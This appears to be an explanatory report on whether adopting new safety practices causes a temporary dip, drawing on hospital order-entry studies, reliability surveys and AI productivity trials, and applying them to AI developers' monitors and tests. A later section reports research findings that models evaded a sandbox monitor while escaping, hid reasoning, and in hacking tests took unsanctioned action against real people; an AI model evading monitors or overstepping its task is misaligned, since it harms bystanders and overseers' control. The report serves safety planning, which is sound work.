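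Outside the technology sector, moving from level 1 to level 3, where a company uses AI in particular products or processes, was associated with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in profit margin. Moving from level 1 to level 5 was associated with a rise of 12.6 points. Technology companies' margins were about 3 points higher at level 3 than at level 1.

The dip outside the technology sector is not very robust. When Yu and colleagues controlled for other changes in each sector each year, it shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The later rise remained after this check, but it depends on only 19 companies. Profit margins also fall when a company spends money on AI, even if the spending doesn't disrupt its work. Adoption had no clear link with revenue per employee, and Yu and colleagues stress that all their results are correlations.

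*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a much bigger loss at American banks. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' funds) fell by 4.28 percentage points after they adopted generative AI. The average return on equity across the full sample of banks was about 10.8 per cent. The fall was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 points at the largest.

These numbers come from only ten adopting banks and 36 others. Kikuchi dated adoption from when a bank's regulatory filings first included one of a list of keywords. Some of the keywords, such as "digital transformation", do not show that a bank was using generative AI. The adoption dates also fall in 2023, a turbulent year for American banks in which Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

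The timing is also a problem, because Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results show the adopters falling behind before they adopted AI and improving in the quarter when they did. Kikuchi suggests that they were paying for preparations. But the method is supposed to show no difference between the groups before adoption, and it showed one. A second method in the same paper found that banks using AI were slightly more profitable than the rest. The study is too weak to be evidence for or against a dip.

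### What makes a dip likely

The clearest warning sign is a firm removing something that works before its replacement works as well. If the replacement disappoints, the firm may have nothing to go back to. A firm with many established routines has more chances to make this mistake, which would explain why the older American factories did so much worse than the younger ones.

Preparation matters too. The factories behind the 44 per cent estimate had few digital records for the AI to learn from and were often far from the managers who could have helped. Factories that make a few products in a continuous flow, which gives AI plenty of regular data, had a smaller loss that was not statistically significant. Having spare staff probably matters as well, because without them a firm whose regular staff must also carry out the change will produce less.

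A dip is unlikely when the new practice fills a gap and somebody else does much of the work to introduce it, as in the Indian plants. It should also be unlikely when only a small part of the work slows down, as with the football makers in Sialkot. But the football makers also show that a firm may not adopt a good idea even when there is no dip.

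## Do practices meant to prevent failures cause more of them at first?

Practices meant to prevent failures can cause more of them at first. When a children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced a computer system meant to prevent medical errors, the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled. But a hospital in Seattle installed the same system with no rise in deaths, and a study of 17 hospitals that switched record systems in a single day found no clear harm. How the hospitals made the change probably explains much of the difference.

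Researchers have studied whether failures fell after software teams and hospitals adopted practices meant to prevent them. These studies are more direct evidence about safety than figures for output and profit.

### Software teams that adopted reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a way of keeping online services working. It began at Google and has spread to many other companies. A team sets a target for its service, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, and measures whether it meets the target. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the team's error budget. Once failures have used up the budget, the team stops adding features and works on reliability. SRE teams also automate much of their routine work and investigate failures without looking for someone to blame.

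DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* tested whether these practices are associated with better reliability. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. In 2022, more than 1,350 of them answered questions about their teams' practices and rated how well their services met reliability targets.

Among teams that used few SRE practices, DORA detected no relationship between the practices and reliability. Beyond a certain level of adoption, using more of them strongly predicted better reliability. DORA calls this a J-curve and tells teams in the early stages to prepare for setbacks.

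A threshold like this would make sense if the practices are complementary. An error budget achieves little if nobody measures failures accurately, or if nobody has the authority to stop releases when the budget runs out. DORA found a similar pattern with security practices, which improved software delivery only in teams that already built and tested every code change automatically.

It is less clear that light adopters get worse. Stanke (2023) writes in *Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report*, an article for Google, that a team practising SRE only lightly is likely "to regress in terms of the reliability experienced by their users". Stanke also wrote the report's chapter on SRE, but the two texts make different claims. If light adoption has no detectable relationship with reliability, a team that takes up a few practices may only have wasted some effort. If the team regresses,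 its users experience more failures than before, which for an AI developer would be a safety dip.

DORA's J-curve also differs from the economists' version in that an organisation often has some early success, then diminishing returns or losses, and finally a lasting improvement. A team on this curve could have a good first month and wrongly conclude that the difficult part was over.

### Why the survey cannot show a team's path

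DORA surveyed different teams at one time and did not follow any of them as they adopted SRE. Reading the results as a path over time means assuming that today's light adopters are where today's heavy adopters once were.

That assumption could easily be wrong. For example, a team with a simple service might use no SRE practices and meet 85 per cent of its targets. Another team, with a complicated service, might meet only 60 per cent, adopt three SRE practices, and meet 70 per cent a year later. A survey at that point would show the second team, a light adopter, doing 15 points worse than the team with no SRE, even though it had improved by 10 points.

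The upper end of the curve has a similar problem. If teams that gain nothing from SRE give it up, the remaining heavy adopters will mostly be teams that it helped. The ratings may also change meaning as a team adopts SRE, because a team that starts measuring its service properly may discover failures it used to miss and rate itself lower.

DORA also tests more than a hundred relationships for each report. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five in every hundred tests would be positive by chance if no real relationships existed. DORA acknowledges this risk and tries to repeat its findings each year. Several of the 2022 results contradicted earlier ones, possibly because the respondents were different. In 2022, 35 per cent had five years' experience or less, compared with 14 per cent in 2021. The threshold for SRE is therefore a plausible hypothesis with some support,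 and there is less support for the early fall in reliability.

### Starting with one team

Stanke advises companies not to introduce SRE everywhere at once, for two reasons. Attempts to change a whole organisation's culture usually fail because they take on too much. And if every team has its early setbacks at the same time, the combined effect on users could be catastrophic.

The second reason holds even if early setbacks are fairly unlikely. When ten teams adopt a flawed practice on the same day, all ten have the flaw. If one team goes first, the other nine keep working the old way while that team finds the flaw, and can then adopt a corrected version.

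If the threshold is real, however, gradual adoption should mean introducing many of the practices in one team before starting on the next. A company that gave every team two or three SRE practices would also be moving gradually, but it might leave every team below the level at which the practices help. An AI developer following this advice might introduce a full set of monitoring practices for one coding agent, including trained reviewers and clear rules for shutting the agent down, before extending them to its other agents.

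### More deaths in Pittsburgh

The hospital evidence is stronger in two respects. Researchers followed the same hospitals over time, and they counted deaths instead of asking staff how well things were going.

Several of the studies concern computerised physician order entry, in which doctors type their orders for medicines and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The software can warn a doctor about a wrong dose, and nobody has to decipher handwriting. Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced such a system in October 2002 and had it running throughout the hospital within six days.

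In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues examined the records of 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died, or 2.80 per cent. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57 per cent. At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died.

After adjusting for other factors that affect a child's survival, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.94 to 5.55, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The season doesn't seem to explain the rise either. The five months ran from October to March, but according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), the increase remained when the researchers compared matching five-month periods.

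Carr and First (2014) note in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* that injuries from medicines had fallen significantly at the same hospital after the change. A manager who tracked only the kind of error the system was meant to prevent would have thought it was working well. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it counted the dangerous requests a new filter blocked but didn't measure how long its staff took to contain the incidents that got past it.

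### Delays and lost conversations

The most likely cause of the deaths was delay. Before the change, staff could write orders while a child was still on the way to the hospital. Under the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. The wait would have been particularly dangerous for the transferred children, many of whom needed treatment immediately.

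Ordering also took longer. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE Can Raise Mortality* (2006) that a doctor might need 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care. If the child suddenly got worse, the doctor could find the record locked because a pharmacist was using it. Nurses, who had previously prepared urgent medicines from a dispensing machine near the bed, now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

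The hospital also lost some informal checks. Doctors spent more time at computers and less at the bedside, where they might have noticed a child deteriorating. They talked less with nurses while giving orders, so nurses had fewer chances to question them. People may not have thought of these conversations as a safety measure until they became less frequent. The older American factories similarly let useful management practices lapse when they adopted AI.

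These explanations are plausible but unproven. *These Are the Technologies That Try Men's Souls* (Gesteland, Nebeker and Gardner, 2006) points out that Han and colleagues did not measure the delays they described. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists the move to a central pharmacy and new staff roles among the changes the hospital made along with the software. Han and colleagues' study therefore cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the new rules around it.

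The rise in deaths seems to have been temporary. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), staff at the Pittsburgh hospital worked to find the causes and reversed the rise. Christopher Longhurst, a doctor who led the introduction of a similar system at Stanford, said in the same article that the rise came entirely from the first three months. This makes Pittsburgh a good example of a safety dip, but not necessarily of a full J-curve, because it is unclear whether the death rate ended up lower than before the change.

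### The same system in Seattle

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same product about a year later. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared the 13 months before and after the change in its intensive care unit, which admitted 2,533 patients in that time. The death rate fell from 4.22 per cent to 3.46 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deaths also fell from 98 per cent to 77 per cent of the number expected given how ill the children were.

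Del Beccaro and colleagues also checked the first five months separately, the length of time Han and colleagues had studied, and again found no rise. Among children transferred from other hospitals, the death rate fell from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent. With only 284 of these children and fewer than 30 deaths, the study could have missed a modest increase, but a rise as large as Pittsburgh's looks unlikely.

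Seattle launched second, so leaders from the two hospitals could meet beforehand to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe the arrangements Seattle then made to avoid the same problems. An AI developer could do something similar, although the examples in the last column are only suggestions.

| Problem in Pittsburgh | What Seattle did | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
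|---|---|---|
| Each order took many clicks | Gave doctors standard sets of orders | Prepare response plans for common incidents |
| Urgent medicines had to wait for the computer | Kept a separate route for emergencies | Let the engineer on duty shut an agent down first and fill in the form later |
| Doctors and nurses talked less | Stressed the need to talk face to face | Have reviewers discuss odd results with the people who ran the tests |

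Comparing the two hospitals does not isolate the effect of preparation. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven experts and concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable", because they differed in design as well as in how the hospitals introduced the system. Still, Seattle's experience shows that this product did not inevitably cause a large rise in deaths.

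### Fewer deaths at Stanford

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to computerised ordering in November 2007. Over the next 18 months, its adjusted death rate was 20 per cent lower than before, a difference that Longhurst and colleagues estimated at 36 deaths. The confidence interval was wide, from a fall of less than 1 per cent to one of 40 per cent. Longhurst said the rate had not risen in the first six months.

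The computer system may not explain the whole decrease in mortality. In Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst stressed that the result was a correlation. Around the same time, the hospital had changed its intensive care staffing and created teams to respond quickly when a patient deteriorated.

Computerising doctors' orders slowed down urgent care in Pittsburgh but sped it up at Stanford, where patients received urgent medicines about 20 per cent sooner after a doctor ordered them. Harm from medicines was already rare at Stanford and did not fall significantly. The difference in speed fits the explanation that delays killed children in Pittsburgh, and if they did, faster treatment may have saved some at Stanford.

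Stanford also knew what to watch for, because its project began a month after Han and colleagues published their results. Those results led the hospital to give its board regular figures on deaths, among 32 indicators that also included the time taken to complete urgent orders. If the new system had caused the same delays as in Pittsburgh, the board would have had a good chance of noticing.

### Was Pittsburgh's change too fast?

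Pittsburgh and Stanford differed more in how they prepared than in how quickly they launched. Gesteland and colleagues called Pittsburgh's six-day launch "audacious", but Stanford also made its change all at once, according to Today's Hospitalist. Stanford had spent almost two years on the project before the launch and adapted the software extensively to its own needs. Pittsburgh used the software largely as it came, and Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, adds that staff had done their training three months before they needed it.

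Hospitals sometimes have good reasons to switch record systems on a single day. Sarasota Memorial, a health system in Florida, planned such a switch for October 2026. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’*, its chief information officer says that moving half the organisation at a time would probably cause more problems. Patients move between departments, so a hospital with two systems could easily have half of someone's record in each.

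This limits where Stanke's advice to adopt practices gradually applies. Gradual adoption works well when teams can operate separately, as many software teams can. An AI developer could try a new monitoring system on one agent without affecting the others. But if it introduced a new emergency procedure in only half the company, people responding to the same incident might follow different rules. For that kind of change, it could be safer to prepare and rehearse for a long time, then switch everyone at once.

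### Results from many hospitals

Single hospitals can be unusual, so studies of many hospitals better show how common dips are. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied 17 American hospitals that introduced or replaced their electronic health records on a single day in 2011 or 2012. These systems hold patients' notes and test results and often include electronic ordering. They compared Medicare patients in the 90 days before and after the switch. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

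The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74 to 7.15 per cent. Safety incidents, such as certain complications of treatment, rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions. Neither change was statistically significant. Barnett and colleagues then subtracted the changes over the same period at 399 other hospitals in the same regions, to account for anything that might have affected all the hospitals, such as a bad flu season. They again found no significant change in deaths, safety incidents or readmissions.

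This surprised the researchers, who had expected "a dramatic spike", Barnett said in MedCity News' *Study: Single-Day EHR Rollout Doesn't Appear to Affect Outcomes* (2016). The result is good evidence that sudden changes do not normally cause large increases in deaths.

The study by Barnett and colleagues does not show that all 17 hospitals were safe. If the hospitals were equal in size and the death rate doubled at one of them, the average would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, roughly the same as the rise that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average could hide a hospital like Pittsburgh's. The study also left out hospitals that switched in stages, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, so it cannot show whether a gradual change would have been better or worse.

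*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) reports the hospital result that looks most like a J-curve. The study covered American hospitals between 2008 and 2013, 3,249 of them according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018). A hospital's death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher for each electronic record function it already had at the start. This disadvantage shrank by 0.09 points a year, so it would have disappeared after about 15 months.

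However, the higher death rate at the start comes from comparing different hospitals, and those with more electronic functions may have differed in other ways too. Lin and colleagues found that death rates fell by 0.21 points a year for each function that hospitals added during the study. They report no initial rise for these functions, although yearly figures could miss a rise that lasted only a few weeks. The study is better evidence that the benefits grow with time than that adoption does harm at first.

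Most other research found no increase in deaths. A 2024 review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, counted 54 results, of which 23 showed a significant fall in deaths, 29 no significant change and two a significant rise. But the count doesn't separate the first months from later years, and hospitals may be reluctant to publish bad results. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised Han and colleagues for their courage in publishing their results and wrote that setbacks with such systems were "all too common".

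### How closely these cases resemble an AI developer

The software teams in DORA's survey work most like an AI developer, but their failures are often easier to notice. When an online shop stops taking payments, customers complain within minutes. A model that sometimes gives dangerous instructions might do so for months before anyone at the developer finds out.

The Pittsburgh case closely resembles incident response at AI developers. Under a new procedure, an engineer who can now shut down a misbehaving agent in seconds might first have to record the incident and wait for a manager's approval. The delay could make serious incidents worse, even if the procedure prevents mistaken shutdowns.

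The comparison with the hospital is much weaker for tests before release. A child in shock gets worse while an order waits in a queue, but a model that nobody is using yet does no harm while it waits for a test. The hospital could not delay treatment until its staff had learned the new system, whereas a developer can usually postpone a release, so what might have been a temporary drop in safety becomes a temporary slowdown.

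Seattle and Stanford benefited from learning about Pittsburgh's failure, but only because Pittsburgh was open about it. A developer has no such example to learn from if it is the first to try a practice or if its competitors keep their failures secret. The 17 hospitals had a similar advantage because many others already used electronic records by then, whereas a developer's new monitoring system may have been written only recently by its own staff.

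Hospitals can also detect a dip more easily than AI developers can, because they have enough patients for a change in the death rate to stand out. Han and colleagues had 75 deaths to analyse. A developer that normally has two serious incidents a year could have four in the year it adopts a new practice and be unable to tell whether the practice caused the increase.

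## Where does the comparison fail for software teams?

The comparison fails in two opposite ways. A software team can avoid much of the early dip, because it can copy its tools, keep the old ones and run both on the same model. But AI models change so quickly that a new safety practice may be out of date before its benefits outweigh the effort of adopting it. A severe failure during the changeover may also do harm that later improvements can't undo.

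Even the evidence that software teams go through a dip is weaker than it looks.

### A dip that Google assumed

In Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the DORA team behind the 2022 reliability survey and a group of Google Cloud consultants advise companies to expect a temporary fall in productivity when their programmers start using AI. They attribute this to programmers needing time to learn the tools, having to check code they did not write, and producing more code to test and approve.

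These causes are plausible, but Google did not measure the dip. The text says "we anticipate" that most organisations will have one and admits that nobody can predict how deep or long it will be. The chart of the curve has no numbers on either axis. The numbers come from a sample calculation for a company with 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each, in which productivity falls by 15 per cent for three months:

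500 × $176,000 × 15% × 3/12 = $3.3 million

The 15 per cent and the three months are both assumptions, which Google invites readers to replace with their own.

The sample calculation also seems to count the same three months twice. It assumes that AI saves 12.5 per cent of everyone's time for the whole year, including the months when productivity is meant to be down, and values this saving at $11 million. If the saving started only after the dip, it would be worth $8.25 million, and the first-year return would be about 6 per cent instead of the 39 per cent Google gives.

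Another assumption in the appendix matters more for safety, namely that the share of software changes that cause a fault rises from 5 to 6 per cent. The company also releases 56 changes a year instead of 50, so it has about 3.4 failures a year instead of 2.5. At four hours of downtime per failure and $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000. Google describes the rise in instability as temporary, but the calculation applies the 6 per cent rate to the whole year. If the higher rate lasted only three months, the extra cost would be about $176,000, mostly from releasing more changes.

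In DORA's 2025 survey, teams that used more AI reported better individual effectiveness, better code and faster delivery, but also less stable software. This is roughly the reverse of a productivity dip. It is more worrying for a safety team than a dip would be, because people who feel productive have little reason to look for problems.

The survey cannot show that the instability is temporary. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a review of 67 sources, Farrag (2026) notes that DORA's 2024 report had already linked a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption with a 7.2 per cent fall in delivery stability. Two surveys in a row have therefore found the problem, though it might still be short-lived for each team, because new teams adopt AI every year.

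### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run experiments on whether AI speeds programmers up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

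The researchers measured the change in the time a task took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive S means that AI slowed people down. S was +19 per cent, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

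Those tools are now well out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer ones in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

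The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but their intervals include zero.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimates.

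### Did people learn, or did the tools improve?

For the ten programmers who took part twice, the change from +19 to −18 per cent looks like the two ends of a J-curve. They may have been slow at first because they were still learning, then become faster with practice. Before the trial, only 44 per cent of the original participants had used Cursor, its main AI code editor.

But the tools also changed. By late 2025, many programmers had moved to agents that could carry out a whole task on their own, so the same ten people might have become faster even if they had learned nothing. To separate the two explanations, METR would have had to vary one thing at a time, for example by giving practised users the old tools again. The 47 new recruits do not provide this comparison, because they were new to the study but not necessarily to AI, and many worked on smaller and less mature projects.

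Whether practice or better tools explain the improvement matters to anyone deciding when to adopt something. If the cause is practice, a company that starts early gets through its slow period early, but if the cause is better tools, a company that waited half a year would have missed the slow period altogether. A safety team considering a clumsy new monitoring system also has to choose between starting now and waiting, and METR's experiments can't settle which is better.

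The closest thing to an observed dip and recovery comes from CircleCI, which sells automated testing to software teams. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that AI-generated code was overwhelming software teams at the start of 2026, with oversized changes and repeated rounds of debugging. Data from more than 22 million automated test runs in August show that success rates on teams' main code have since recovered from a five-year low, but most teams are still not delivering software faster. The recovery does not clearly rise above the starting level, and it too could be due to better models.

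### Going back to the old version

Part of the dip in a factory comes from physical limits. A new machine may need the old one's floor space, and once the old one has been scrapped, the factory can't return to it when the new one has problems.

A test suite is a set of files, so copying it takes almost no effort, every team can have the new version on the same day, and the old version stays in storage. If a new monitoring system performs badly on Monday morning, its engineers may be able to restore Friday's version by lunchtime. A developer that gives up a working practice should therefore still be able to return to it.

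Still, a team can go back to an earlier version only if it has prepared for that. When AI helped Spotify more than double its monthly code changes, the company had to rework its testing and its ability to reverse changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Somebody also has to notice that the new version is worse, and restoring the files does not bring back staff who have left.

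Going back also doesn't undo failures that have already reached users. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or weapon instructions that a user has already read.

### Two tests on the same model

An AI developer can run the old test suite on one copy of a model and the new suite on an identical copy, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same child once with paper orders and once with electronic ones. If the developer repeats each test enough times to average out the randomness in the model's answers, any remaining difference in the results comes from the tests.

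A developer therefore doesn't need a switchover. It can keep making decisions with the old suite until the new one has proved reliable, then drop the old one or keep both. Staff can test a new monitor in a similar way, by running it on recordings of a coding agent's actions and counting the dangerous ones it misses, while the old monitor stays in use on the live agent. But a recording cannot show how the agent would have reacted if the new monitor had blocked it.

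Running two checks at once takes computing power, which a developer can buy, and reviewers' attention, which is harder to get. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each of two live monitors wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. One monitor produces 100 false alarms a day, and both together could produce nearly 200. Three reviewers who can each check 40 alarms a day would keep up with one monitor. With two, they might leave about 80 alarms unread, and the developer would be less likely to catch something serious, even with both monitors working.

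### How much of the building AI can do

In the imaginary evaluation team at the start, the dip came from moving four of the eight people from testing to writing a new suite. AI can now do some of that writing. Models are good at programming tasks with a clear, checkable result, and writing the software that runs a test and records its score is largely that kind of task.

AI models are much weaker at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Models have less practice at avoiding this because developers cannot easily train them on work that can't be checked automatically.

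This limits how much AI can shrink the dip. If a new suite takes four weeks of programming and eight weeks of choosing tests and checking that the scores are valid, AI that does the programming in one week shortens the project from 12 weeks to nine. The remaining work also falls on the most experienced evaluators, and ordinary testing suffers most when they are away from it.

### What a team cannot copy

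Skilled attention is already the scarce resource in ordinary software work. Farrag cites data on more than 10,000 programmers, in which a 98 per cent increase in accepted code changes came with a 91 per cent increase in review time and no improvement in what their organisations delivered. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure on reviewers in a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The burden also seems to move up to engineering leaders. In an Atlassian survey covered in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), they reported spending more time than programmers did on managing and correcting AI output.

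Evaluators also need time to learn which of a new tool's warnings to believe. Their impression of the tool is poor evidence that it works, since METR's programmers thought they were a fifth faster when they were a fifth slower. They first need to see the tool give right and wrong answers on cases they understand.

Advice to ordinary software teams about checking AI output can mislead a safety team. Google calls the time spent on this checking a "verification tax" and warns that the dip deepens when programmers doubt every line. A company that sells an app has reason to keep that time down, but checking is a safety team's job. A safety team that got through its dip faster by trusting a new monitor sooner would have better productivity figures but might be missing more problems.

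The routines for acting on a warning are the hardest to copy. A developer can easily download another company's escalation rules, but they help only if the engineer on duty overnight knows whom to call and the person who answers is willing to stop a profitable product. As the hospital in Pittsburgh found, a procedure that looks sensible can take away a shortcut that staff relied on in emergencies. People find such problems only by using the procedure, though they can do this in a rehearsal.

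Some of the dip therefore remains. It should be smaller than in a factory and should come mostly from overloaded or inexperienced people.

### Tests for models that keep changing

Footballs have had the same panels for decades, so the cutters in Sialkot could expect a new skill to stay useful, but AI evaluators can't be sure that theirs will.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year:

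2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If a team takes three months to build a test suite for models that can manage ten-hour tasks, models will be able to manage tasks of nearly 18 hours by the time it is finished, and they may pass every hacking test in it. An agent that works for longer also takes more actions, so a monitor has more to read and the agent can spread a harmful plan over more steps that each look innocent.

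ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long people take. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so the easier early stretch does not explain away their recent progress.

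METR's work shows how quickly an evaluation can stop being useful. METR had to add much longer tasks to its collection to keep measuring the best models. Its experiment on programmers became unreliable within about a year because people no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitoring has a similar problem. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, as well as its actions. Reading the reasoning helps only as long as models need to write down their plans.

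The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

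AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can do. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

These conditions were deliberately harsh. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The newest model AISI tested, under a code name, reached 32 per cent, so the rate has not risen steadily. A model that is harder to monitor may also misbehave less often, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models as possibly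 becoming both safer and harder to monitor.

The pace has surprised AISI's researchers. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how oversight methods might degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A monitor that a developer began building in May could therefore have become less useful by the time it was ready, even if the developer made no mistakes.

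### Repeated dips, or a slow decline

Suppose a developer's old test suite catches 60 per cent of serious faults. The developer takes two quarters to build a new one that would catch 90 per cent of the faults in today's models. Both suites lose a fixed fraction of their power each quarter as models change. The developer keeps the old suite in full use while building the new one, so the changeover itself causes no dip in the curve.

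| Quarters since the design | Old suite, losing a tenth | New suite, losing a tenth | Old suite, losing a fifth | New suite, losing a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 60% | – |
| 1 | 54% | – | 48% | – |
| 2 (new suite ready) | 49% | 73% | 38% | 58% |
| 3 | 44% | 66% | 31% | 46% |
| 4 | 39% | 59% | 25% | 37% |

If the suites lose a tenth of their power each quarter, the result looks like a J-curve, but adopting the new suite does not cause the initial fall. The share of faults caught falls from 60 to 54 per cent as the old suite weakens, then jumps to 73 per cent when the new one launches. Within half a year of the launch, it is below 60 per cent again.

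If the suites lose a fifth each quarter, the developer never gets back to 60 per cent. The new suite still catches 1.5 times as many faults as the old one would have, but someone waiting for the J-curve to turn upwards would conclude that it had failed. When models are changing this fast, a developer should compare a new practice with what the old one would be achieving now.

A developer that keeps replacing its tests may therefore go through a series of small dips, each followed by a recovery that the next generation of models wears away, while one that replaces them too slowly may see only a decline. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gave a similar warning about the industry, saying that progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk".

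Some practices go out of date more slowly. A test of whether models can do a ten-hour hacking task may be useless in six months, but a clear rule about who can stop a release should work just as well for a model that can do a 100-hour task. Habits that people are slow to learn may also stay useful the longest.

### Losses that later gains do not repay

A company can put a dollar value on an hour of downtime, and it can earn back the money it loses in a dip. In Google's sample calculation, the company loses $3.3 million to the dip and recovers its first-year investment in about eight months.

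AISI had a different kind of failure during its own testing. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI gave AI agents internet access to test their hacking ability, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI could change its procedures afterwards, but it could not undo what had happened to those people. The incident also shows that trying out a new test alongside the old one is not automatically safe, since the test itself can do harm.

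AISI responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring of the tests. It reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most of its testing by the start of October. For some weeks AISI learned less about how dangerous new models were, but the pause kept the same failure from happening again while the controls were weak.

A developer could argue that later improvements in safety make up for the dip on average. Suppose the chance of a severe failure is normally 0.10 per cent a month, rises to 0.30 per cent for three months during a changeover, and then settles at 0.05 per cent. The dip adds 0.6 percentage points of risk and the better practice removes 0.05 points a month, so it takes 12 months of improved safety to offset the dip.

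That argument requires the improvement to last a full year. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that year. If the new practice stops working after six months, the changeover has added more risk than it removed. The argument also assumes that avoiding a failure next year compensates for causing one today. This assumption is false when a failure is so large that neither the developer nor anyone else gets a chance to use the lessons learned.

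## If reported failures rise after a new check, has safety fallen?

A rise in reported failures after a new check does not necessarily mean that safety has fallen. A better check finds failures that the old one missed, so a developer can report more failures even if fewer occur. This can make a successful new practice look like the start of a J-curve.

The number of failures a developer reports is the number that happened multiplied by the share it detected:

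R = F × d

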